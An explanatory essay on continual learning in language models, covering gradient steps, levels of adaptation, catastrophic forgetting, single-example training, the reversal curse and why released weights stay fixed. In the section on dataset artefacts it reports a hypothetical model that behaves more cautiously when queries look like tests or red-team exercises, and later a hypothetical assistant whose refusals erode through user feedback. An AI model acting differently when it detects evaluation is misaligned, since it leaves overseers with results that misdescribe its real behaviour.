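# Continual learning in frontier language models, and what its absence means for evaluation

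## What does it mean for a language model to learn from an example?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large collections of writing and release them as chat assistants, coding tools and components of other software. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use, without the loss of earlier abilities. Released models do little of this. *The sleep framework*, an October 2026 Google Research post introducing one attempt at continual learning, still described deployed language models as "largely static".

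A test score describes a model as it was during the test, and it is only useful if people later use the same model. It also matters whether the model can learn from the test while taking it. Both points depend on what "learning" means, and the word covers several quite different processes.

### Weights and the gradient step

A language model contains a network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly activity in one unit affects the other. Together, the weights determine how the model responds to any input. They start out random, as the AI news publication Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful.

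The adjustment works like this. The training software feeds the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software then looks at the token that really did come next and computes an error, which researchers call the loss:

L(w) = −log p_w(next token | text so far)

Here w stands for all the weights together. If the model gave the right token a probability of 10%, the loss is about 2.3; at 50% it is about 0.7. Next the software computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which shows how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It then moves every weight a small distance the other way:

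w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

The symbol η is the learning rate, a small positive number, and the whole operation is one gradient step.

A toy model with a single weight, w, shows the arithmetic. The model multiplies its input by w, which is currently 2. For the input 1 it predicts 2, but the right answer is 3, so the squared error is 1. The slope of that error with respect to w is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step raises the weight to 2.2, so the prediction becomes 2.2 and the error falls to 0.64. The step also changes the answer for the input 5 from 10 to 11, although the example did not include that input. Language models likewise use the same weights for many tasks, which is why training on new material can damage old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

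In practice, the software usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples and repeats the step a very large number of times. Developers then adjust the weights further with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the updates. They then stop changing the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) likewise distinguishes a training phase from an execution phase. Machine-learning researchers often call the execution phase "test time", which is confusing because the term covers any use of a trained model, not only tests.

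### One correction, followed through

Suppose an accountant asks a chat assistant to summarise her company's first quarter, and the summary covers January to March. She replies that the company's financial year starts in April. The software adds her message to the context, which is the text the model can read when it answers. The next summary covers April to June. Ten minutes later she asks about the second quarter and, without repeating the correction, gets a summary of July to September.

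Researchers use the term in-context learning for a change in behaviour caused by material in the context. OpenAI first demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020, according to Transformer. No gradient step takes place, so every weight has the same value after her correction as before it. The answer changed because the model applied the same weights to a longer text. Telling the model that it did a good job also leaves the weights unchanged and only adds a sentence to the context.

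Then she closes the session, and the context is lost. The next morning the assistant offers her January to March again. It would do the same even if she had corrected it in a hundred separate sessions.

The exception is a product with a memory store, meaning notes or files that the software keeps outside the weights and reads back into later contexts. Transformer describes the memory of Anthropic's assistant Claude as a separate database that the model can consult much like an attached file, and compares Claude to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The software might save the line "financial year starts in April" and place it in the context of the next session. This helps only if the software saves the right note and retrieves it at the right moment. If someone deletes the note, the old behaviour returns, because the weights never changed.

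Her correction could still affect the weights of a later model. Developers may collect feedback from users, train a new version on it, test that version and release it. Her remark, among many others, might then have some effect on how the new version responds. But she would by then be using a different model, and the one she corrected would have learned nothing in its weights.

### Four levels of adaptation

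*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems by which part adapts and how long the adaptation lasts. It describes a frozen baseline and three levels of continual learning above it.

| Level | What can change | How long the change lasts | What becomes of the accountant's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | It affects no later answer |
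| In-context | The context | Until the session ends | It holds for the rest of the session |
| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | It comes back if the software retrieves the note |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or other parameters of the system | Across sessions | It can shape later answers with no note to retrieve |

Writers on AI commonly call a model "frozen" when its weights no longer change. Pacchiardi and colleagues call a whole system frozen only if it treats each query independently, so that even its answer to the second message in a chat would take no account of the first. An ordinary chat assistant is not frozen in this sense, although its weights are fixed, and it sits at the in-context level.

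The storage-based level includes the memory features of chat products, agents that write files for their own later use, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and pastes the relevant passages into the context. The parameter-based level is slightly broader than "learning in the weights", since it also covers changes to how several models within a system are connected. One system can combine several levels. A store or a set of weights may serve one user or all users. If the accountant's correction went into weights that all customers share, it could change the answers given to companies whose financial year does start in January.

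The same paper puts the scheme into symbols. A session is everything that happens within one context, and a turn is one exchange within it. After turn t of session s the system has an internal state z_{s,t}, which may include earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories and the weights. When a new input x arrives, the system draws its output y from a probability distribution that depends on both:

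y ~ p(· | z_{s,t}, x)

The state then changes according to the input, the output and any external feedback, by whatever mechanism the system has. A frozen system's state does not change, so z_{s,t} = z_{0,0} for every session s and turn t, and the output distribution depends only on x.

We can split a system's state into weights w, context c and memory store m. The accountant's correction changes c, which is cleared when the session ends. A purely in-context system therefore starts the second session in the same state as the first, and assigns the same probabilities to the possible answers when asked the same question. In a storage-based system the correction changes m, and in a parameter-based one it changes w, so the same question can get a different answer in a new session.

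A frozen system has a fixed distribution of answers to a given question, but language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the answer can change without any learning. To show that a system had learned from an example, a tester would have to ask the question many times before and after the example and find that the frequencies of the answers had changed.

Whether earlier conversation counts as input or as state depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Chat software typically gives the model the transcript so far along with the newest message. It is correct to describe the transcript either as part of the model's input, with the same text always producing the same probabilities, or as a state that builds up in the product as a whole. The same model can therefore behave as though each question were its first or draw on everything earlier in the session, depending on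 the harness, which is the software around a model that feeds it tasks, manages its context and gives it tools.

### What counts as continual learning

Researchers disagree about which of these levels count as continual learning. In older usage, the term meant training a network on task B without destroying its ability at task A. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning (2026)* compares eight adaptation methods on one small model. It treats the older definition as too narrow for language models and redefines the goal as growing competence while the world changes. In its experiments, an update may change the weights, edit the instructions at the top of the context, write to an external memory or attach an extra component.

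A broad definition in current use requires only persistent updates during deployment. The updates may be to the weights, the context, a memory store, the harness or the tools. Systems that meet this definition can still differ in how well they learn, which depends on how often they update, how much they gain from each experience and how much they forget.

Pacchiardi and colleagues count adaptation that disappears at the end of a session, which a definition requiring persistence would include at most as a weak case. But they exclude one-time fine-tuning by a user and new versions released by a provider because, in their view, neither is continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience.

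The narrow definition requires the model's weights to change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay explicitly excludes memory features and document retrieval because harmful changes to the weights are harder to undo. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Updates to the weights can also alter the refusal of dangerous requests that the model learned in training. Wilf-Townsend likewise reserves the term for a model that updates its encoded information during use.

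Fazl Barez, the essay's author, also co-authored the broader four-level scheme, but the two definitions need not conflict. The narrow definition suits someone asking how to undo a change, while the broad one suits someone asking whether the system on sale still behaves like the one evaluators examined. For the second question, a note in a database can matter as much as a change in the weights. Pacchiardi et al. share this second concern, which is why they argue for evaluating how behaviour develops over time instead of at a single point.

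The choice of definition determines whether products already on the market are continual learners. A chat assistant with a memory feature counts as one under the broad definition but not the narrow one. Without that feature, the same assistant qualifies for Pacchiardi's in-context level and little else. Headlines saying that continual learning "has arrived" and that it "remains unsolved" could therefore both accurately describe the same product.

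Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor trains its coding model on interactions with real users and produces a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, every five hours. Use therefore changes the weights quickly, but only through a separate training process that the company runs to make each new version. A programmer who corrects Composer does not change the weights that answer her five minutes later. Under the narrow definition, this is probably best called very frequent retraining, though the distinction becomes less clear as the interval shrinks. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend knew that Cursor updated its Tab model several times a day, and still wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a brain does.

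Saying that a model "learns" or "does not learn" from examples is nearly useless to an evaluator unless we specify which part changes: the weights, the context or the memory store.

### Stateless systems, stateful systems and dataset artefacts

A stateless system answers each item using only that item. A spring balance is stateless because its reading depends on what hangs from the hook now, not on what hung there a minute ago. A stateful system can also use what happened on earlier items. A customs officer who has found contraband in three red suitcases will look harder at the fourth. Whether the officer is right depends on whether smugglers tend to use red suitcases or the first three were a coincidence.

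Test sets contain accidental regularities of the same kind. A dataset artefact is a regularity that predicts the right answer, or marks the item as a test, but is not part of the skill the test is meant to measure. A familiar example is a multiple-choice exam in which the longest option is usually correct because the teacher worded true statements more carefully than false ones. A pupil who notices this can score well in a subject she never studied. A less familiar kind of artefact reveals that the item is a test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay describes a hypothetical model that has come to behave more cautiously when it meets formal queries, or phrasings typical of red-team exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The results would then describe the model's behaviour under testing rather than with ordinary users.

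An artefact in a dataset harms a measurement only if the system under test responds to it. Fixed weights seem to offer evaluators some protection, on the reasoning that a model that does not learn from individual examples cannot pick up accidental patterns in the test it is taking. Suppose the longest option is correct in 70 out of 100 questions, and a model answers all 100 with the same weights. Can its score still depend partly on the length of the options, and if so, how?

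## What happens when a trained model is updated on one new example?

Suppose a developer wanted to store the accountant's correction in the weights and ran a gradient step on the sentence "the company's financial year starts in April". The step would make that sentence more probable. As in the one-weight model, it could also change other answers, and the model might still fail if asked about the same fact in a different way. A model with only two weights is enough to show how the step can damage other answers.

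### A worked example with two weights

The model takes two numbers as input, multiplies each by its own weight and adds the results. In symbols, it predicts w · x. Its weights are w = (1, 0). It has already learned an old example, the input x1 = (1, 0) with the right answer y1 = 1, and predicts it exactly. Now a new example arrives: x2 = (1, 1), with the right answer y2 = 0. The model predicts 1, so its error is 1. For the loss we take half the squared error:

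L(w) = ½ (w · x − y)²

The gradient of this loss is the error multiplied by the input, which for the new example is 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). A step with a learning rate of 0.5 therefore subtracts 0.5 from both weights:

w = (1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

The model now correctly predicts 0 for the new example. For the old example it predicts 0.5 instead of 1, so the loss on that example has risen from 0 to 0.125.

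To see where the 0.125 comes from, write δ for the change in the weights, here (−0.5, −0.5), and expand the old example's loss L1 around the starting point:

L1(w + δ) = L1(w) + ∇L1(w) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H holds the curvature of the loss, which is how fast its slope changes as the weights move. The model fitted the old example exactly, so the loss and its slope start at zero. The loss is also quadratic, so the only term left is the curvature term, ½δᵀHδ. Here δᵀHδ = (x1 · δ)² = (−0.5)² = 0.25, so the curvature term is 0.125.

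The step itself was δ = −η e x2, where e is the error on the new example. Putting this into the curvature term gives the damage in general:

rise in L1 = ½ η² e² (x1 · x2)²

The damage to the old answer therefore grows with the learning rate, the model's error on the new example, and the overlap x1 · x2 between the two inputs. If the new input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the old answer would not have changed. Here both inputs have a 1 in the first position, so both use the first weight. The gradient depends only on the new example and the current weights, so the step changes this shared weight as much as the second one.

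A smaller learning rate reduces the loss on the old example only if training stops before the model has learned the new one. Halving the rate to 0.25 cuts that loss to a quarter, but the model then predicts 0.5 for the new example and needs more steps. Every step on the new example alone moves the weights along the same straight line, and the only point on that line that fits the example is (0.5, −0.5). Training until the model has learned the new example therefore leads to the same loss of 0.125 on the old one.

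Yet the model has enough capacity to fit both examples. With the weights (1, −1), it predicts 1 for the old example and 0 for the new one. If the software starts from (0.5, −0.5) and alternates between the two examples with the same learning rate, ten rounds bring the weights to about (0.97, −0.97), and further rounds bring them closer to (1, −1). The model forgot the old example because the software computed its step from the new one alone, when the goal was to fit both.

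Researchers state the general goal in the same way. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, define it as finding one set of weights θ that minimises the summed loss over all tasks:

min_θ Σ_t E_{(x,y)~D_t} [L(f_θ(x), y)]

D_t is the set of examples for task t, and E is the average over them. A system that trains on tasks one after another usually has access only to the current D_t, so it has to lower one term of the sum without measuring how the others change.

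A language model almost never fits its old data exactly, so the slope term ∇L1(w) · δ matters too. Its sign depends on whether the old and new examples pull the weights in the same direction. If they do, the update also improves the old answer, which Chen and colleagues call backward transfer. If they pull in opposite directions, even a very small step makes the old answer worse. *RL's Razor* (2025) measured this alignment using clothing pictures as the old data. The steps that most changed the network's outputs on the new task also tended to point in the direction that raised the loss on the old pictures.

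### Catastrophic forgetting and the stability-plasticity trade-off

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They taught a small network the single-digit sums that involve adding one, then trained it on those that involve adding two, and the network forgot the first set. They called this catastrophic interference, an older name for catastrophic forgetting. The loss is called catastrophic because it is sudden and severe, whereas people who learn a second set of sums mostly remember the first.

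A network has to be plastic enough to learn new material and stable enough to retain the old. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity trade-off, and *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) traces the term to work by Stephen Grossberg in 1982. In the two-weight model, a learning rate of zero keeps the fit to the old example intact but learns nothing, while a rate of 0.5 fits the new example perfectly but damages the fit to the old one.

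De Lange and colleagues also found that this balance can fail unnoticed. They trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks, mixing stored examples of old tasks into the training on each new one, a common defence against forgetting. They tested the classifiers after every update, whereas researchers normally test only at the end of each task. On a benchmark of 20 tasks, the usual end-of-task measure gave an average accuracy of 32.9%. Between those tests, accuracy on previously learned tasks fell to an average low of 0.5% before partly recovering. They named this drop the stability gap and found in a controlled experiment that it widens when successive tasks are less alike.

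Updating on one example at a time probably increases forgetting, because averaging over a batch partly cancels out the peculiarities of single examples. In *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), a very small network trained on a curve-fitting task forgot less as the batch size grew to 10, after which forgetting levelled off above zero. The network had only one hidden layer, so the result can't be used to choose a batch size for a language model.

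### The effect of scale

*Transformer* writes that catastrophic forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the toy networks of 35 years ago. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen disagrees, arguing in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that the field drew the wrong lesson from testing small networks on many tasks. Companies train a language model in stages, first on web text, then on examples of instructions and answers, then by reinforcement learning, and the material differs greatly from stage to stage. He reasons that this procedure would not work if each stage wiped out the one before.

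He mainly credits size and pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks are closer to orthogonal, so they overlap less. The damage formula above shows why this should help. Two random directions have an average squared overlap of ½ in two dimensions and 1/1,000 in 1,000 dimensions. Real examples are not random, however. Two sentences about financial years share words and subject matter, so their gradients will overlap in a network of any width.

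Several experiments support him. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes the earlier ones. Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger pretrained models forget less. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that wide networks forget less than deep ones with the same number of weights. Mehta and colleagues found that pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch, and attributed this to pretrained weights lying in flatter regions of the loss. In the expansion above, H is small in a flat region, so the same step does less damage.

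Lampinen adds that a model that fails an old task often retains much of what it needs for that task in its inner layers. Retraining only the output layers then restores the ability fairly easily. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) likewise locates forgetting near the output, in the weights attached to tokens that never occur in the new training data. These findings help developers who can repair the model, but not users who get wrong answers before it is repaired.

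The argument from training stages is limited because developers choose the data and learning rates for each stage, smooth the transitions between stages, and can test the result and try again. Their success shows that they can control interference under these conditions, but not that it would stay under control in a single update on whatever a user typed. Lampinen lists such precautions among the reasons for the improvement, and says that scale and pretraining have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

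Newer measurements are also less uniform than his account suggests. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) supports his account. It found that during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, small models could lose up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more. But *RL's Razor* trained models of several sizes on science questions and found the same trade-off in all of them: they reached high accuracy on the new questions only by losing a good deal of performance on older benchmarks. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models over a wide range of abilities and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting, except in a few abilities, such as citing sources, where small models did worse.

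*A Deafening Silence* offers one explanation for the disagreement. It measured forgetting as a rise in loss in Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. In the smallest model it reports, with 160 million weights, the loss rose by up to 3.1 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), which means the probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 22. In the model with 12 billion weights, the loss rose by only 0.10 nats, and the probability fell by about a tenth. But every model received the same amount of new text, so the large one received far less per weight. Large models also forgot when they were trained on more new text, and the paper calls their forgetting "deferred rather than absent".

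The effect of model size on forgetting therefore depends on what a study holds constant. For a fixed amount of new training, a larger model usually forgets less. When models are instead trained to a given standard on the new task, the advantage shrinks and in some experiments vanishes, much as a smaller learning rate in the two-weight model only postponed the damage. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reporting on a seminar of continual-learning researchers, concluded that the field needs systematic studies across model scales to find out when size alone is enough. On present evidence, one short update to a large pretrained model is unlikely to cause wholesale forgetting, but we don't yet know how much smaller errors add up over thousands of such updates.

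### Training on a single example

Large language models may be able to learn from a single example, although neural networks traditionally needed to see each item many times. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, found signs of this while fine-tuning a model for a competition, using three passes through a dataset of multiple-choice science questions. Training loss normally falls gradually, but theirs fell in steps, from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first pass and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the end of the second, and barely moved in between. The first drop came just as the questions began to repeat, which suggests that the model had learned from seeing each one once.

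They first looked for a bug, then ran a cleaner test. They trained the model on the questions twice in the same order, varying the learning rate within each pass. On the second pass, the loss was very low for questions the model had first seen at a high learning rate, and higher for those it had first seen at a low one. This is what we would expect if the model had learned from a single exposure, and learned more when the learning rate was higher. Meanwhile, the loss on questions outside the training set rose for a time because the model had become overconfident.

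Howard and Whitaker called their work early and asked readers for other explanations. Their result is about recognizing exact questions, each seen once per pass among many others, and it does not show that the model learned much science from any one of them. They also warned that if a model learns this fast, a single odd counter-example might outweigh ten ordinary examples before it.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examines how training on one text affects the rest of a model's knowledge. The team wrote 1,320 short texts with a language model's help, ranging from plain facts to scrambled words. Each contained one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" or "haggis". One text claimed that people gather in the cold centres of hurricanes, and that the joy they feel there is most often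 associated with the colour vermilion. In a separate run for each text, the team trained a model with that text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight, filling the other seven places with unrelated material.

They then compared probabilities before and after. The memorisation score measures whether the model learned the text:

S_mem = P_after(keyword | original text) / P_before(keyword | original text)

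The priming score measures how far the keyword spread. It is the same ratio averaged over other prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

S_prime = average over prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

After training on the hurricane text, the model sometimes gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The keyword spread much less to prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs. Sun and colleagues could predict this spread, which they call priming, from the probability the model gave the keyword in its original text before the update. Priming followed when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that level. The pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. It was visible after three presentations of the text, even when they were spaced twenty batches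 apart.

This fits the damage formula, in which a larger error on the new example leads to a larger step and more harm elsewhere, but only where there is overlap. When the team rewrote the most disruptive texts to make the keyword less surprising, priming in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 75%, which is good evidence that surprise is a cause of priming. But the formula cannot be the whole explanation. Memorisation and priming rose together over the first five steps in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism. The relation between surprise and priming was much weaker when the text was placed in the context instead of being used for training.

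Reinforcement learning has given the most striking result from a single example. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model from Alibaba, repeatedly on one mathematics problem. At each step, the model attempted the problem several times, a program marked each final answer right or wrong, and a gradient update made the better attempts more probable. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

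The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in each round of training, and training ran for well over a thousand rounds, so "one example" here means more than a million attempts. The model also learned little from the content of the problem. One of the most effective problems asked for the speed of the wind on a sail, and the model already carried out nearly all the steps correctly before training. The official answer was 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. The model soon solved the training problem almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising long afterwards.

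The training seems to have brought out ability that the model already had. Wang and colleagues report that correcting the format of the model's answers accounted for part of the gain from the full set and from some single problems. They also found that rewarding varied output, without checking any answer, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 percentage points. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem engineered to combine several subjects worked better than natural ones. No single mathematics problem contains the facts of biology, so the improvement there also suggests that the model was using knowledge it already had. This kind of training would do little for the accountant, whose correction contains a fact that the model could not have known.

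### Storing a sentence and being able to use it

A model fine-tuned on a fact stated in one order may fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The facts came in groups of 30, and each fact had 30 paraphrases that all put the name and the description in the same order. For facts trained with the description first, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked questions such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the questions gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, when given a description, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders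 did not help.

The loss function explains much of this. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but nothing in the loss rewards the model for producing A after B, and the gradient makes no use of the logical connection between "A is B" and "B is A". The update on the hurricane text spread to sentences that merely resembled it, while this update fails to reach a sentence that follows from the training example. In both cases, the effect of a step seems to depend on which inputs use the same weights in the same way, and not directly on logical relations.

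*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two sides of a sentence does not always give a valid conclusion. "Alice's husband is Bob" supports "Bob's wife is Alice", but "eagles are birds" does not support "birds are eagles". A fair test of the reversal curse therefore has to use the proper inverse of each relation rather than literally reversing the sentence.

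Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They call this evidence tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. The parent is usually the less famous of the two, and the internet has fewer sentences that begin with the parent. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, and rare facts may occur in only one order.

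Later results cast doubt on some researchers' view that the curse is a basic limit of models that predict text from left to right. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the training data let a model with a billion weights answer 50% of reversed questions, compared with almost none after ordinary training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already found that GLM, which has a different training objective, reached about 80% on a task where Llama scored zero.

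But a model that passes the test may not have formed the single, flexible idea of the fact that a person would have. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) confirmed that Gemma-3 4B, a more recent model, still scores close to zero after standard training. They then trained the model to fill in hidden parts of each training sentence, which raised its accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45.0%. Accuracy fell back to 0% when they never hid the entity that the reversed question would ask for, so the model had to practise producing that answer in order to improve.

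Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity for a fact and for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier could not distinguish between a step from a fact to its reverse and a step to an unrelated fact. This suggests that the model had stored the fact and its reverse separately. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, as they acknowledge, so a more complicated link could still exist.

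These effects are weaker when the sentence is in the model's context instead. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same dataset in two ways, by fine-tuning the model on it and by pasting it into the context. On reversals about the invented celebrities, the model was almost always right with the dataset in its context but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it kept choosing names it had seen as answers in training.

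Their other tests gave smaller differences. They built an artificial world of 110 categories with nonsense names, so that pretraining could not help, and described it in 2,200 short documents. Here fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. The documents contained many connected facts about each category, which probably gave the model another way to work out the answer. Putting the documents in context still gave better results overall, though only minimally so when the model knew just one fact about a category and had to infer the rest. The team tested a single model, and the made-up words may have hurt its performance, but other studies have found both failure after fine-tuning and success in context in several models.

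Lampinen and colleagues then combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. They had a model read the documents in its context and write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset often matched the model's performance in context and sometimes beat it. To put the accountant's correction into the weights, a developer would therefore need much more than her one sentence. The training set would have to include questions about each quarter, the question of which client starts its year in April, and examples of other companies whose year still starts in January.

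## Why do developers keep a released model's weights fixed?

Suppose the developer wrote that larger training set, and the update taught the model when the accountant's financial year starts without making any other answer worse. A company that ran such updates while customers were using its assistant would still face problems that have little to do with forgetting, some much more serious than others. It would have to decide which remarks are worth learning, pay for the training, keep one customer's data out of another's answers, and keep track of which version of the model was in use at any moment.

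### Most conversations contain no answer key

A gradient step needs an error to reduce. In pretraining, that error is measured by comparing the model's prediction with the actual next token of the passage. In the one-problem mathematics experiment, a program compared each final answer with the official one. Conversations rarely provide such a clear check. If the accountant writes "thanks" and leaves, the summary may have been right, or wrong in a way she hasn't noticed. If she leaves without a word, she may be satisfied or may have given up. Even an explicit correction can be mistaken, or can be true only of her company and a few others.

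Averaging over many users removes some of this uncertainty. Suppose one of two possible answers is better, and each user's reaction has a 60% chance of favouring it. A single reaction then favours the worse answer 40% of the time, but the majority of 101 independent reactions does so only about 2% of the time. However, averaging does not remove bias. If 60% of users prefer the worse answer because it flatters them, more data only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' satisfaction. People who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually refuses less, although nobody set out to attack it.

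Live use also gives the software only one attempt at each situation. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that are both easy to check and "grindable". In coding, a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same problem in identical simulated environments. An online order is just as easy to check, but a thousand agents can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would block them. The accountant asks her question once and sees one summary, so the software has no record of how she would have reacted to a different one.

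This is a strong reason not to update a model on a single conversation, but a weaker reason not to update it on the pooled reactions of many users, at least in fields where a reaction is a reliable sign of quality. Pooling doesn't help the accountant, though, because nobody else is correcting the assistant about her company.

### The memory that training needs

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB in the usual 16-bit format, at 2 bytes per weight, and training it takes far more memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated in *ZeRO* how much memory is needed with Adam, one of the most popular optimisers (rules that turn gradients into changes in the weights). The simple rule in the first section needed only the current gradient, but Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients (the momentum) and one of their squares (the variance),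 and uses them to set the size of each step. The software holds these averages and a second copy of the weights in the more precise 32-bit format, because rounding to 16 bits could wipe out a small step.

| What the memory holds | Bytes per weight | For 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
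| Momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Variance, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total for training | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Serving the model (running it to answer customers) needs only the memory in the first row, plus working memory for the conversations in progress. With processors that have 80 GB of memory each, the company needs at least two to serve the model and at least fourteen to train it. Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results used to calculate gradients. For GPT-2, which has only 1.5 billion weights, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the activations at about 60 GB for a batch of 32 passages of a thousand tokens. Recomputing most of them when needed reduces this to about 8 GB but takes a third more computation.

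These requirements are not much of an obstacle for a single shared model. The company needs only one training copy, however many copies serve customers, and the method in *ZeRO* divides that copy among processors. Dividing the 1,120 GB across 64 processors puts 17.5 GB on each. The company already owns such equipment because it trained the model.

Storing separate weights for each of a million users would take 140,000 terabytes before any training began. Serving the model would also be slower and more expensive. A processor has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. When users share the weights, one reading can serve many of them at once, but with personal copies the processor would have to read a different set for each user.

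Adapters avoid most of this cost. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that software trains while leaving the original ones alone. In the common low-rank version, each large table of weights W gets a correction made from two thin tables, B and A:

W_new = W + BA

If W is 8,192 by 8,192, B is 8,192 by 16, and A is 16 by 8,192, then W contains about 67 million numbers. B and A together contain 262,144, or 1/256 as many. If that ratio held throughout the 70-billion-weight model, each user's adapter would have about 273 million weights. It would take 0.55 GB to store and, at 16 bytes per weight, about 4.4 GB to train. A million adapters would need about 550 terabytes of storage, compared with 140,000 for a million full copies of the model, and all the users could share one copy of the original weights.

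So cost practically rules out a full personal model for every customer, but not personal adapters. Adapters don't provide a better learning signal, though. Adding BA to W also changes the model's answers to other questions, so a user's adapter can damage old abilities for that user.

### One customer's data in everyone's answers

If customers share the weights, whatever the model learns from one customer can appear in its answers to another. Suppose an accountant pastes in her company's unpublished revenue and the developer trains the model on the conversation. The update makes that figure more probable after similar text, so a competitor who asks about the company might see it. Howard and Whitaker's experiment suggests that one exposure can be enough for a model to recognise a passage. Deleting the stored conversation would not undo the update.

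The privacy risk depends on what the model is trained on. Training directly on customers' text carries the most risk. Reinforcement learning carries less, because it makes the model's own successful answers more probable and uses the customer's reaction only as a score, but those answers can still repeat names and figures from the conversation. Personal adapters would keep one user's data away from other users. But the company would then have to check that each user's version was still safe, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring individual models could raise privacy concerns of its own.

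Shared weights also let outsiders tamper with the model. People often illustrate this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. It denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent game developer, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Fortune*. Microsoft suspended the account after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 posts, and apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

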